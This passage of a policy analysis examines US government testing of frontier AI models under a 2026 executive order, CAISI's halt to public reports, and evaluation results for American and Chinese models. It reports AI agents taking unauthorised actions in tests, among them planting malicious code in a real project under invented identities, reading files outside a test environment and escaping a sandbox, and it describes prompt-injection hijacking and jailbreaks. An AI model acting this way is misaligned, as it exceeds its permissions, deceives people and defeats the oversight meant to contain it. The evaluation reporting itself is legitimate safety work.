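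Conner also asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer is unknown, and it matters a great deal to UK AISI. The trusted partners, the threshold and the number of designations are also unknown.

Later measures address some of the risks the order leaves out, but they don't select models for testing. In October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force asked the president's science and technology council to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState. The force has until 1 February 2027 (120 days from 4 October) to recommend how the government should oversee AI, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

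CAISI, the NSA and CISA also issued ten voluntary practices on 16 October for companies whose AI agents take significant actions without being instructed to. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls them the first government guidance of their kind. They show that CAISI can still work on loss of control and collaborate with the agencies that run the classified benchmark. But companies apply the practices themselves, and the practices give no government office access to a model.

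The White House Accord of September, a separate voluntary agreement, also relies on company controls. On 3 December, officials and six companies set its deadlines: each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Three ways to choose a model

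Governments have used three main methods to decide which models deserve attention. The 2023 US order set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations used in training, and the European Union's AI Act sets one of 10²⁵. The 2026 order uses measured cyber capability. Officials can also choose a model because it worries them.

A developer can easily estimate training compute before training starts, without any testing. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the 2023 threshold.

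But a compute threshold measures the computing used to make a model rather than the model's abilities. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below even the European threshold. Improvements after training, such as better tools, can also make a model more capable while adding little to the total. And a compute threshold can select a large model that is harmless.

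A capability threshold deals with this by testing the model directly, but someone must have the model and test it well before the rule can select it. An evaluator who gives a model poor tools may wrongly place it under the threshold. The test also misses any danger it was not built to measure. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American benchmark with the EU's public criteria, which a company can apply to its own model without asking anyone.

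Discretion is the fastest method, and it lets officials respond to dangers that no rule covers. In June 2026, before the framework was ready, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Altman replied that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government picking the customers, teiss reported.

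Officials using discretion can miss models they have not heard of or do not understand. They can also treat similar companies differently, and outsiders cannot easily tell a real security concern from favouritism. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that developers may see their products suspended with little notice, under criteria the public has never seen.

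### Four invented models

Examples with invented models and an invented threshold make the differences easier to see. Suppose the NSA's benchmark has 40 cyber challenges and a model must solve at least 24 to be covered.

| Model | Training operations | Challenges solved on average | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil | 4 × 10²⁶ | 32 | American and closed; due for release in six weeks |
| Fern | 6 × 10²⁵ | 16 | American and closed; gives expert help with pathogens |
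| Kite | 3 × 10²⁵ | 23 | Foreign and open-weight |
| Vault | 2 × 10²⁶ | 30 | American; used only inside its developer |

The next table shows which models each rule would select. The rows on computing apply only the numerical threshold and ignore other legal conditions.

| Rule | Anvil | Fern | Kite | Vault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations (US, 2023) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 10²⁵ operations (EU) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
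| Cyber threshold (2026 order) | Yes | No | Usually not | Yes, if its developer submits it |
| August framework, as reported | Yes | Perhaps | No | Unclear |
| Official discretion | Probably | If someone raises the alarm | Too late to delay release | If officials hear of it |

Every rule is likely to cover Anvil, but their requirements differ. The 2023 order required its developer to report its own test results, while the 2026 order let the developer choose whether to have officials test the model.

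The 2026 order does not cover Fern. The 2023 order would not have covered it either, because Fern was trained mostly on ordinary text and that order's lower threshold for biological models would not have applied. CAISI could still test Fern if the developer had an agreement with the office and offered access. Biosecurity remains one of CAISI's duties, so the gap in the order is less serious while CAISI has the staff and access to cover it.

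Kite's result depends partly on luck. If it has the same chance of solving each challenge and averages 23 out of 40, it will solve 24 or more in about 44 per cent of test runs. With 400 challenges and a threshold of 240, it would pass only about 17 per cent of the time. A larger benchmark therefore gives a fairer result but costs more to run.

CAISI can still test Kite after its release, as it did with Kimi K3. Excluding foreign open-weight models from a framework for pre-release access makes little difference, because their developers would rarely offer that access anyway. Excluding American open-weight models makes less sense. Nobody can recall a model's parameters once they are published, so testing before release is more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones.

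Vault easily passes the cyber threshold, and the order covers models "under development". But the 30 days of access are counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, and Vault has no release date. Unreleased models can still do damage, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before the company had offered them to customers. The 2023 order would have required Vault's developer to report its plans before training began. Under the 2026 order, officials may not know that Vault exists unless the developer chooses to tell them.

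## The halt to public reports

While officials were drafting and carrying out the June order, CAISI lost much of its freedom to tell the public about its work. In May 2026, a notice about its new testing agreements disappeared from NIST's website. In June, according to press reports, White House officials told the office to stop publishing assessments of AI models. CAISI kept testing, and in July it published two reports on Chinese models. It does not appear to have published one on an American model since the instruction.

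### The notice that disappeared in May

On Tuesday 5 May, NIST posted the notice, which named Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as new partners. CAISI took it down that Friday, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026). The following Monday the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). On 4 June the notice was still missing from NIST's list of CAISI's publications.

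The removal is well documented, but every explanation of it comes from unnamed sources. The Post attributed it to feeling within the White House. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, whose article Hindustan Times republished, that White House officials had ordered the removal while the executive order was being completed. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself over who gets to* reports that CAISI's staff were given no reason for the removal order.

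The timing suggests a motive for removing the notice. Officials were arguing over whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should test new models, and whether testing should stay voluntary. The national cyber director's office had proposed a large evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence, and Commerce officials opposed it. The notice announced voluntary agreements between Commerce and three more companies, which made both questions look settled. Officials who wanted a different outcome had a reason to remove the notice, and even a neutral official might have thought it premature.

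Removing the notice didn't cancel the agreements, which the press had already reported. But the notice was an official source for basic facts about the programme, such as the number of evaluations CAISI had completed (more than 40). Anyone who wanted to check those facts after the removal needed a saved copy.

### The June instruction

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out the order. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross. In the remarks the Journal printed, she neither confirmed nor denied the halt and gave no reason for it.

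The evidence for the instruction comes mainly from the Journal's unnamed sources, and later accounts add little confirmation. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeated the Journal's story and got no immediate response from the White House or CAISI. Two members of Congress who wrote to the administration about the halt also cited the Journal. Transformer reported the halt as a fact but gave no source.

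An unnamed Commerce official later claimed that Lutnick had invited Cairncross around April to help manage CAISI. If true, this would help explain why the office took instructions from Cairncross, who did not run the Commerce Department.

Officials disagreed about what the halt meant. Some told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. Others were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had talked to administration officials about preserving CAISI's power. David Sacks had warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models.

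The Journal's sources added that CAISI was still evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. NIST's own documents support this. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story, so CAISI almost certainly tested it after the reported instruction. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July.

### What CAISI published afterwards

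NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and they updated it on 12 August. So the halt either did not apply to all reports or ended within about five weeks.

Officials may have lifted the halt early, exempted Chinese models from it, or approved the two reports individually. An early end is the least likely explanation. The Journal's sources had tied the halt to carrying out the order, and only in August, after both reports had appeared, did the White House announce that it had finished the framework. If officials had lifted the halt in July, CAISI could also have published results on American models, but it apparently did not.

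That last point is weaker than it looks, because CAISI rarely published such results before the halt. NIST's list from early June includes only a handful of evaluations of named models. The joint tests of American models with UK AISI date from 2024, and the latest evaluation on the list is of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Most of the 40-plus evaluations never led to a public report. An exemption for Chinese models would therefore have left CAISI's publications much as they were before June. It would also fit the administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, but no official has announced such an exemption.

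The reports on Chinese models may have become narrower too. In his August letter, published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Representative Ro Khanna cited press reports that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story republished by ABC News, reported in November that the office had "stopped publishing its research". The two July reports show that this is not true of the whole period since June, but it may be true of the autumn, at least for model assessments. On 24 November the office's page at NIST listed only the GLM-5.2 assessment under "News and Updates", but the page is incomplete because it omits the later Kimi K3 report. In October the office helped issue the voluntary practices for AI agents, which are guidance for companies rather than test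 results.

The evidence fits a partial halt best, and the administration has not announced an end to it.

### Who used the reports

When CAISI publishes an attack that worked on one model, other developers can check their own models for the same weakness. Suppose its evaluators find that instructions hidden in a web page can make one company's agent send private files to a stranger. If CAISI tells only that company and the security agencies, the company can fix its agent, but a small firm building a similar one probably won't hear about the weakness until someone attacks its customers. The five companies with testing agreements can at least learn about faults in their own models from CAISI, while smaller firms depend much more on published work.

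Outside researchers use the reports to check the government's methods as well as the companies' claims. For part of the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A researcher with access to the model can repeat that part and dispute the result, which isn't possible if the evaluation is unpublished. When the reports stop, researchers also lose a source that the developers do not control. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues more broadly that claims about AI safety still depend on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select.

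Some government findings reach the public through system cards, but the developer decides what to include. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered but none from CAISI. Readers cannot tell from the cards whether CAISI found nothing worth listing or the companies left its findings out.

Businesses choosing between American and Chinese models have lost less information, because both July reports covered Chinese models. A hospital that wants to run a free Chinese model on its own servers can learn from NIST's summary that people who host an open-weight model can bypass its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist jailbreaks. But the hospital also needs to know how the American alternative behaves, and it may have only the developer's claims to rely on.

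Federal agencies are in a better position than private buyers because their officials can get advice from CAISI without a public report. They can do so through CAISI's agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, evaluate AI at the purchasing stage.

Members of Congress use the reports to question the administration. Khanna's letter quoted the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and asked Lutnick how he would respond. Khanna could ask that question in public because CAISI and UK AISI had published the finding. Members can request private briefings instead, but they cannot repeat classified material at an open hearing, and staff without clearance cannot help check it.

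Foreign governments lose information as well. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that American allies were among those unsure how the new review would work. Britain is partly protected because UK AISI tests some models jointly with CAISI. Countries without such a partnership rely more on public reports.

### The case for secrecy and the replies to it

The best argument for secrecy is that a report on a model's hacking ability can help attackers. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's Mythos had found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. A detailed evaluation of such a model could show an attacker which software to target and how the testers got past the safeguards. National security officials argued that intelligence agencies should evaluate such models before release. A published result could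 also reveal some of what those agencies know about foreign attackers.

Secrecy may also help the government get access to models. A company risks less by handing over an unreleased model without its safeguards if the government won't publish an embarrassing report in the week of the launch. According to Axios, the new framework was expected to include rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that UK AISI's early access to models has been under threat because the institute relies on developers' goodwill. But they wrote about access in general, and their argument does not show that publishing results drives companies away.

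These arguments justify leaving out details, and sometimes delaying a report, but they are much weaker reasons to publish nothing about a model. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) names the model and gives its success rates and the number of steps it completed in a simulated attack on a corporate network. An attacker can learn from the success rates that the model is good at hacking, which Anthropic had already announced, but not how to use it. UK AISI has also published cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both of which anyone can download. In 2024 it left its biology findings out of the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published the rest.

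An office could divide a finding into parts. Suppose an evaluator uses a particular prompt to get past a model's safeguards, and the model then takes control of the pumps in a simulated water system in six of ten attempts.

| Reader | What the office shares | When |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The prompt, full records of all ten attempts and the flaws the model used | At once |
| Security agencies and water companies | The flaws, the affected software and advice on defence | At once |
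| The public | The success rate, the general type of attack and whether the developer has fixed the safeguards | After the fix, or by a fixed date |

Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often warn the manufacturer privately and publish later, on a set date. Without that date, a developer could keep a finding secret by never completing the fix. The method works less well for open-weight models because a fix does not reach copies people have already downloaded.

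In July, CAISI published results on two Chinese models, one already available to download and the other due for open release within days. It apparently published nothing on closed American models, whose developers can still repair their safeguards. This choice is a little odd, and fear of helping attackers does not fully explain it. One defence is that attackers can test a downloadable model themselves, so a report gives them little they could not find out, while defenders need the warning.

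The new benchmark is classified, but the June order does not require CAISI to stop publishing its own, unclassified evaluations. The NSA could keep its tests secret while CAISI published results from different ones. If both agencies tested the same model, however, an adversary might use CAISI's public score to guess what the NSA had found, which might give officials a good reason to withhold that score.

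According to The Next Web, Commerce officials also warned that testing by the intelligence agencies would discourage companies from cooperating voluntarily and lead other countries to see the tests as a weapon. Public reports help with the second problem, because a foreign government has more reason to believe the result of an American test of Kimi K3 if it can repeat the test than if it has to trust American intelligence agencies.

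Outside checks would also help if the agencies that run the classified tests are short of staff. The Brennan Center noted that the administration had cut a third of the staff at CISA, one of the agencies building the benchmark, and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. CISA's partners may be able to make up for these losses, but outside researchers can't check whether they have.

### Two letters from Congress

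Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on 26 June. Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical, but asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He argued that open findings help researchers and AI companies, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. His wording leaves room for redactions. He set no deadline and did not ask why the reports had stopped.

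Senator Ted Budd's office published the letter four days later under a firmer headline, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The GLM-5.2 assessment came out three weeks after the letter's date and covered the kind of model he had emphasised. The letter may have helped, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August and asked him to justify the removal of the notice, the blocking of the assessments and the departures of CAISI's two previous heads. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, how the department would prevent incidents like Kimi K3's escape from a testing environment, and how it would measure the risks of Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director. *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*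 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) gives 1 September as the deadline for a reply.

Khanna asked why the administration had blocked the reports but did not ask it to publish results on American models. Budd's request was broader and covered CAISI's research in general. His letter shows that questions from Congress began in June, two months earlier than the Associated Press reported.

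Neither man could force an answer to his letter, because a single senator cannot issue a subpoena and Khanna is the senior member of his committee's minority, which normally cannot issue one alone. It is unclear whether either received a reply. In November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the office.

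## Which models and risks were assessed before and after

In 2026 CAISI's results for American models became much harder to find, while UK AISI's kept appearing. CAISI began publishing detailed tests of Chinese models in September 2025, but by May 2026 its reports no longer included scores for Chinese Communist Party propaganda. It is hard to tell from these changes in publication whether CAISI tests less, because it had published only a handful of the more than 40 evaluations it had completed by May 2026.

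### American models

In late 2024, US AISI and UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published a joint report on each. They do not appear to have published another joint report on an American model. Since then, many of the government test results on American models have appeared in developers' system cards or in CAISI's reports on Chinese models.

CAISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025 to compare Chinese models with them. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in web applications, GPT-5 scored 65.6 per cent and Opus 4 scored 66.7 per cent.

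In April 2026 the public could still see work by both offices. UK AISI published its cyber results for Claude Mythos Preview and called the model "a step up over previous frontier models", according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds*. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections on the cyber evaluations by CAISI and UK AISI.

CAISI published its own scores for Mythos Preview in July, in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. It had tested three American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. These safeguards are filters that run alongside a model, and members of the public cannot turn them off. The refusals trained into the models stayed in place.

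| Score, per cent | Building attacks from known flaws (ExploitBench) | Hard capture-the-flag challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |

Mythos Preview was much better at building attacks, while GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the capture-the-flag challenges, so one test would not have been enough to rank them.

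CAISI published these scores after the reported instruction to stop publishing, so some new results on American models still reached the public. But it included them for comparison, and said very little about the American models' weaknesses while discussing those of GLM-5.2 at length.

UK AISI's work on GPT-5.6 is much easier to follow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, covers the flagship model, Sol, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. UK AISI had early access to Sol, which solved 95 per cent of the institute's expert-level cyber tasks, against 85 per cent for GPT-5.5, but the margins of error (about 10 and 12 points) overlap.

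Sol completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in seven of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in two. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so this is fairly good evidence of progress but not proof. UK AISI concluded that Sol could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, and warned that real company networks are larger and more complex.

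UK AISI also tried to get past the safeguards on GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI improved them in response. In every round, the testers found jailbreaks that worked across many cyber requests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the testers reported, but UK AISI expects further testing to turn up similar ones.

Ticong reports that UK AISI researchers counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs, and that 17 of the actions involved Claude Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the figures do not show how often customers would see such behaviour.

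CAISI does not appear to have published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, the leading American models of the autumn.

### CAISI's absence from the system cards

In July Transformer reported that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list flaws found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card supports this, with four sections on UK AISI's tests and none on CAISI's. The four sections cover cyber capabilities, alignment, safeguards and monitorability, which is how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. The GPT-5.5 card, published three months earlier, had a section on each office.

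The claim about Anthropic's card depends on Transformer's reading of it. Anthropic does credit another outside tester in the card, the research organisation METR. METR's results agreed with the company's view that Mythos 5 falls well short of human engineers in AI research.

CAISI may be absent because it did not test the models, it tested them and found nothing, it kept its findings private, or the companies used its findings without naming it.

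CAISI probably tested the Anthropic model. Transformer reports that the office seems to have done so days before the model went offline that summer. There is no similar report about GPT-5.6. CAISI could still have tested GPT-5.6, although it had only a small part in the decisions about the model's release.

If CAISI had tested GPT-5.6's safeguards, it would probably have found flaws, because UK AISI got past them in every round. CAISI might have measured only what the models could do, and so had scores to report but no flaws. But OpenAI gave CAISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 its own section, so testing only capabilities would not explain why the GPT-5.6 card has no such section.

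Of the possible reasons the GPT-5.6 card omits CAISI's results, secrecy best fits the dates, but nobody has confirmed it. The GPT-5.5 card came out in April, in June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, and the GPT-5.6 card came out in July. Officials may have extended the instruction to results in company documents, or OpenAI may have left the results out to be safe. CAISI's agreements also allow classified testing, and a company could not put classified results in a public card.

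Companies also report some findings without naming the tester. OpenAI says that four private organisations tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 but does not name them. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that "a partner" saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment and read files outside it. The partner could be CAISI, METR or a private company. If officials wanted CAISI's results kept quiet, they might ask a company to report them without naming CAISI, so their wish could explain both the secrecy and the missing credit.

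CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic models, so secrecy or missing credit is the more likely explanation for them. CAISI may not have tested GPT-5.6.

### Five reports on Chinese models

CAISI published the first of five reports on Chinese models on 30 September 2025. As described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the evaluators compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. They found the following:

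- **Capability:** The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber.
- **Hijacking:** An attacker can try to take over an AI agent by giving it malicious instructions that lead it away from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than leading American models.
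- **Jailbreaks:** With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.
- **Propaganda:** The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.
- **Cost:** One American model cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

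NIST's announcement gives the 12 to 1 ratio without the underlying percentages, which could be 12 and 1 or 60 and 5. Lutnick's claim in the announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" was true in cyber, where GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent of one set of challenges and DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 40 per cent. The gap was much smaller on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, where the best American model scored 90.2 per cent and V3.1 scored 89.0 per cent.

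In December 2025 CAISI reported on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only modestly better than V3.1. It scored 56.2 per cent on real software repairs, against 54.8 per cent for V3.1 and 66.7 per cent for Opus 4. The report included propaganda scores but no results on hijacking or jailbreaks.

CAISI then tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on 1 May (CAISI, 2026). It ran nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

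| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard capture-the-flag challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

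CAISI calculates the overall rating with a method that psychologists developed for marking exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then finds the values that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

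On this scale V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. But the method reduces each model to one number, and V4 Pro was much closer to the leaders in science and mathematics than in cyber. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from only part of the test.

DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly, and some of the tests were not public. A buyer who read only DeepSeek's figures would have thought the model considerably better than CAISI found it to be, which is one of the best arguments for government testing. However, V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks.

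CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covered more kinds of risk. CAISI rated the model's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its cyber ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months old. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused to build attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks. It answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, but CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

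The last of the five reports, published on 23 July, was the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model between its launch on 16 July and the planned release of its weights by 27 July, so defenders had some warning before anyone could download it.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the model gained full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
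| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | not given | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The result for GLM-5.2 in the first row comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. It has no active defenders and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so Kimi K3's one complete attack does not show that it could break into a well-guarded company.

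The evaluators called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests they could run, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on that benchmark in their assessment and 21.4 per cent in CAISI's own earlier report, so a difference of a few points between reports means little.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro separately. It chose them because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model at release. It tested them on simulated networks and on cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty.

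### The end of published censorship scores

The five reports did not all cover the same risks:

| | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hijacking | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
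| Safeguards | Yes | No | No | Cyber and biology | Cyber only |
| Censorship and propaganda | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The last published censorship scores are for Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI asked the model politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured the average share of Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. The share was about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic, so testing only in English would have missed most of the effect.

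CAISI's own reports therefore confirm Ro Khanna's complaint, based on a press report, that such findings had disappeared. But in his letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, he also accused the office of a "refusal to publish". The evidence doesn't establish a refusal, because CAISI may have stopped running the tests.

The June instruction cannot explain why CAISI began leaving out censorship, because CAISI had already omitted it from its V4 Pro report, published more than a month earlier. The omission attracted little notice at first. When Senator Budd praised CAISI's work on Chinese models in late June, he cited the V4 Pro report and did not mention the missing scores.

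There are two innocent explanations. The Kimi K3 assessment was a quick cyber test with limited access to the model. The evaluators tested V4 Pro in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and CAISI changed its head twice, and they may have decided that cyber was more urgent. Neither explains the 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 well, because CAISI ran that model on its own servers and had time for several other kinds of test.

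Officials may also have kept the results private, as the AI Action Plan allowed. The government has run such tests privately before. The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows* reports that Reuters saw an American memo in which officials had scored DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 on how closely their answers matched Beijing's talking points. NIST still listed "malign foreign influence" among CAISI's subjects in late November 2026, so CAISI has kept this duty even though it no longer publishes results.

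Other governments publish some work of this kind. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built products on Chinese models had trouble removing the models' political guidance. The finding is useful to a company choosing a model, but it does not replace CAISI's scores for each important new release.

### The record model by model

| Model | Testers | Timing | Published results |
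|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), October 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI | Before release | Cyber, biology, software and AI development, safeguards |
| OpenAI o1, December 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI | Before release | Cyber, biology, software and AI development |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Both offices | Before release | Safeguards, in Anthropic's summary |
| GPT-5, 2025 | CAISI | After release, for comparison | Cyber and other capabilities |
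| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, 2025 | CAISI | After release | Cyber and other capabilities, hijacking, safeguards, propaganda |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | CAISI | After release | Cyber and other capabilities, propaganda |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI, separately | Published in April and July | Cyber; other capabilities from CAISI |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | CAISI and UK AISI | In time for the system card | Cyber |
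| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI and UK AISI, separately | After release | Cyber; other capabilities from CAISI |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | UK AISI; apparently CAISI | In time for the system card (UK AISI) | Flaws and unauthorised actions found by UK AISI; nothing from CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI and UK AISI, separately | After release | Cyber; other capabilities, hijacking and safeguards from CAISI |
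| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | UK AISI | Before release | Cyber, alignment, monitorability, safeguards |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Both offices, jointly | After launch, before the weights | Cyber |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Not UK AISI before release | | None from either office |

CAISI published far fewer results on the leading American models after the spring of 2026. UK AISI filled much of the gap until Anthropic refused it early access to Mythos 5.1. If reports that CAISI kept testing are correct, officials still receive results that nobody outside government can examine.

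Testing bodies have always given less attention to models just below the most capable ones. CAISI tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 mini to compare them with Chinese models, not to look for dangers. OpenAI treats Sol, Terra and Luna as having High capability in cyber and in biology and chemistry, but it describes giving UK AISI early access only to Sol for the cyber tests. It used its own results for Sol to rule out the Critical level for the smaller Terra and Luna. Relying on Sol's results is reasonable for capabilities, because a weaker model should not succeed where Sol failed, but it works less well for safeguards, because Luna lacks one of the new protections that OpenAI added to Sol and Terra.

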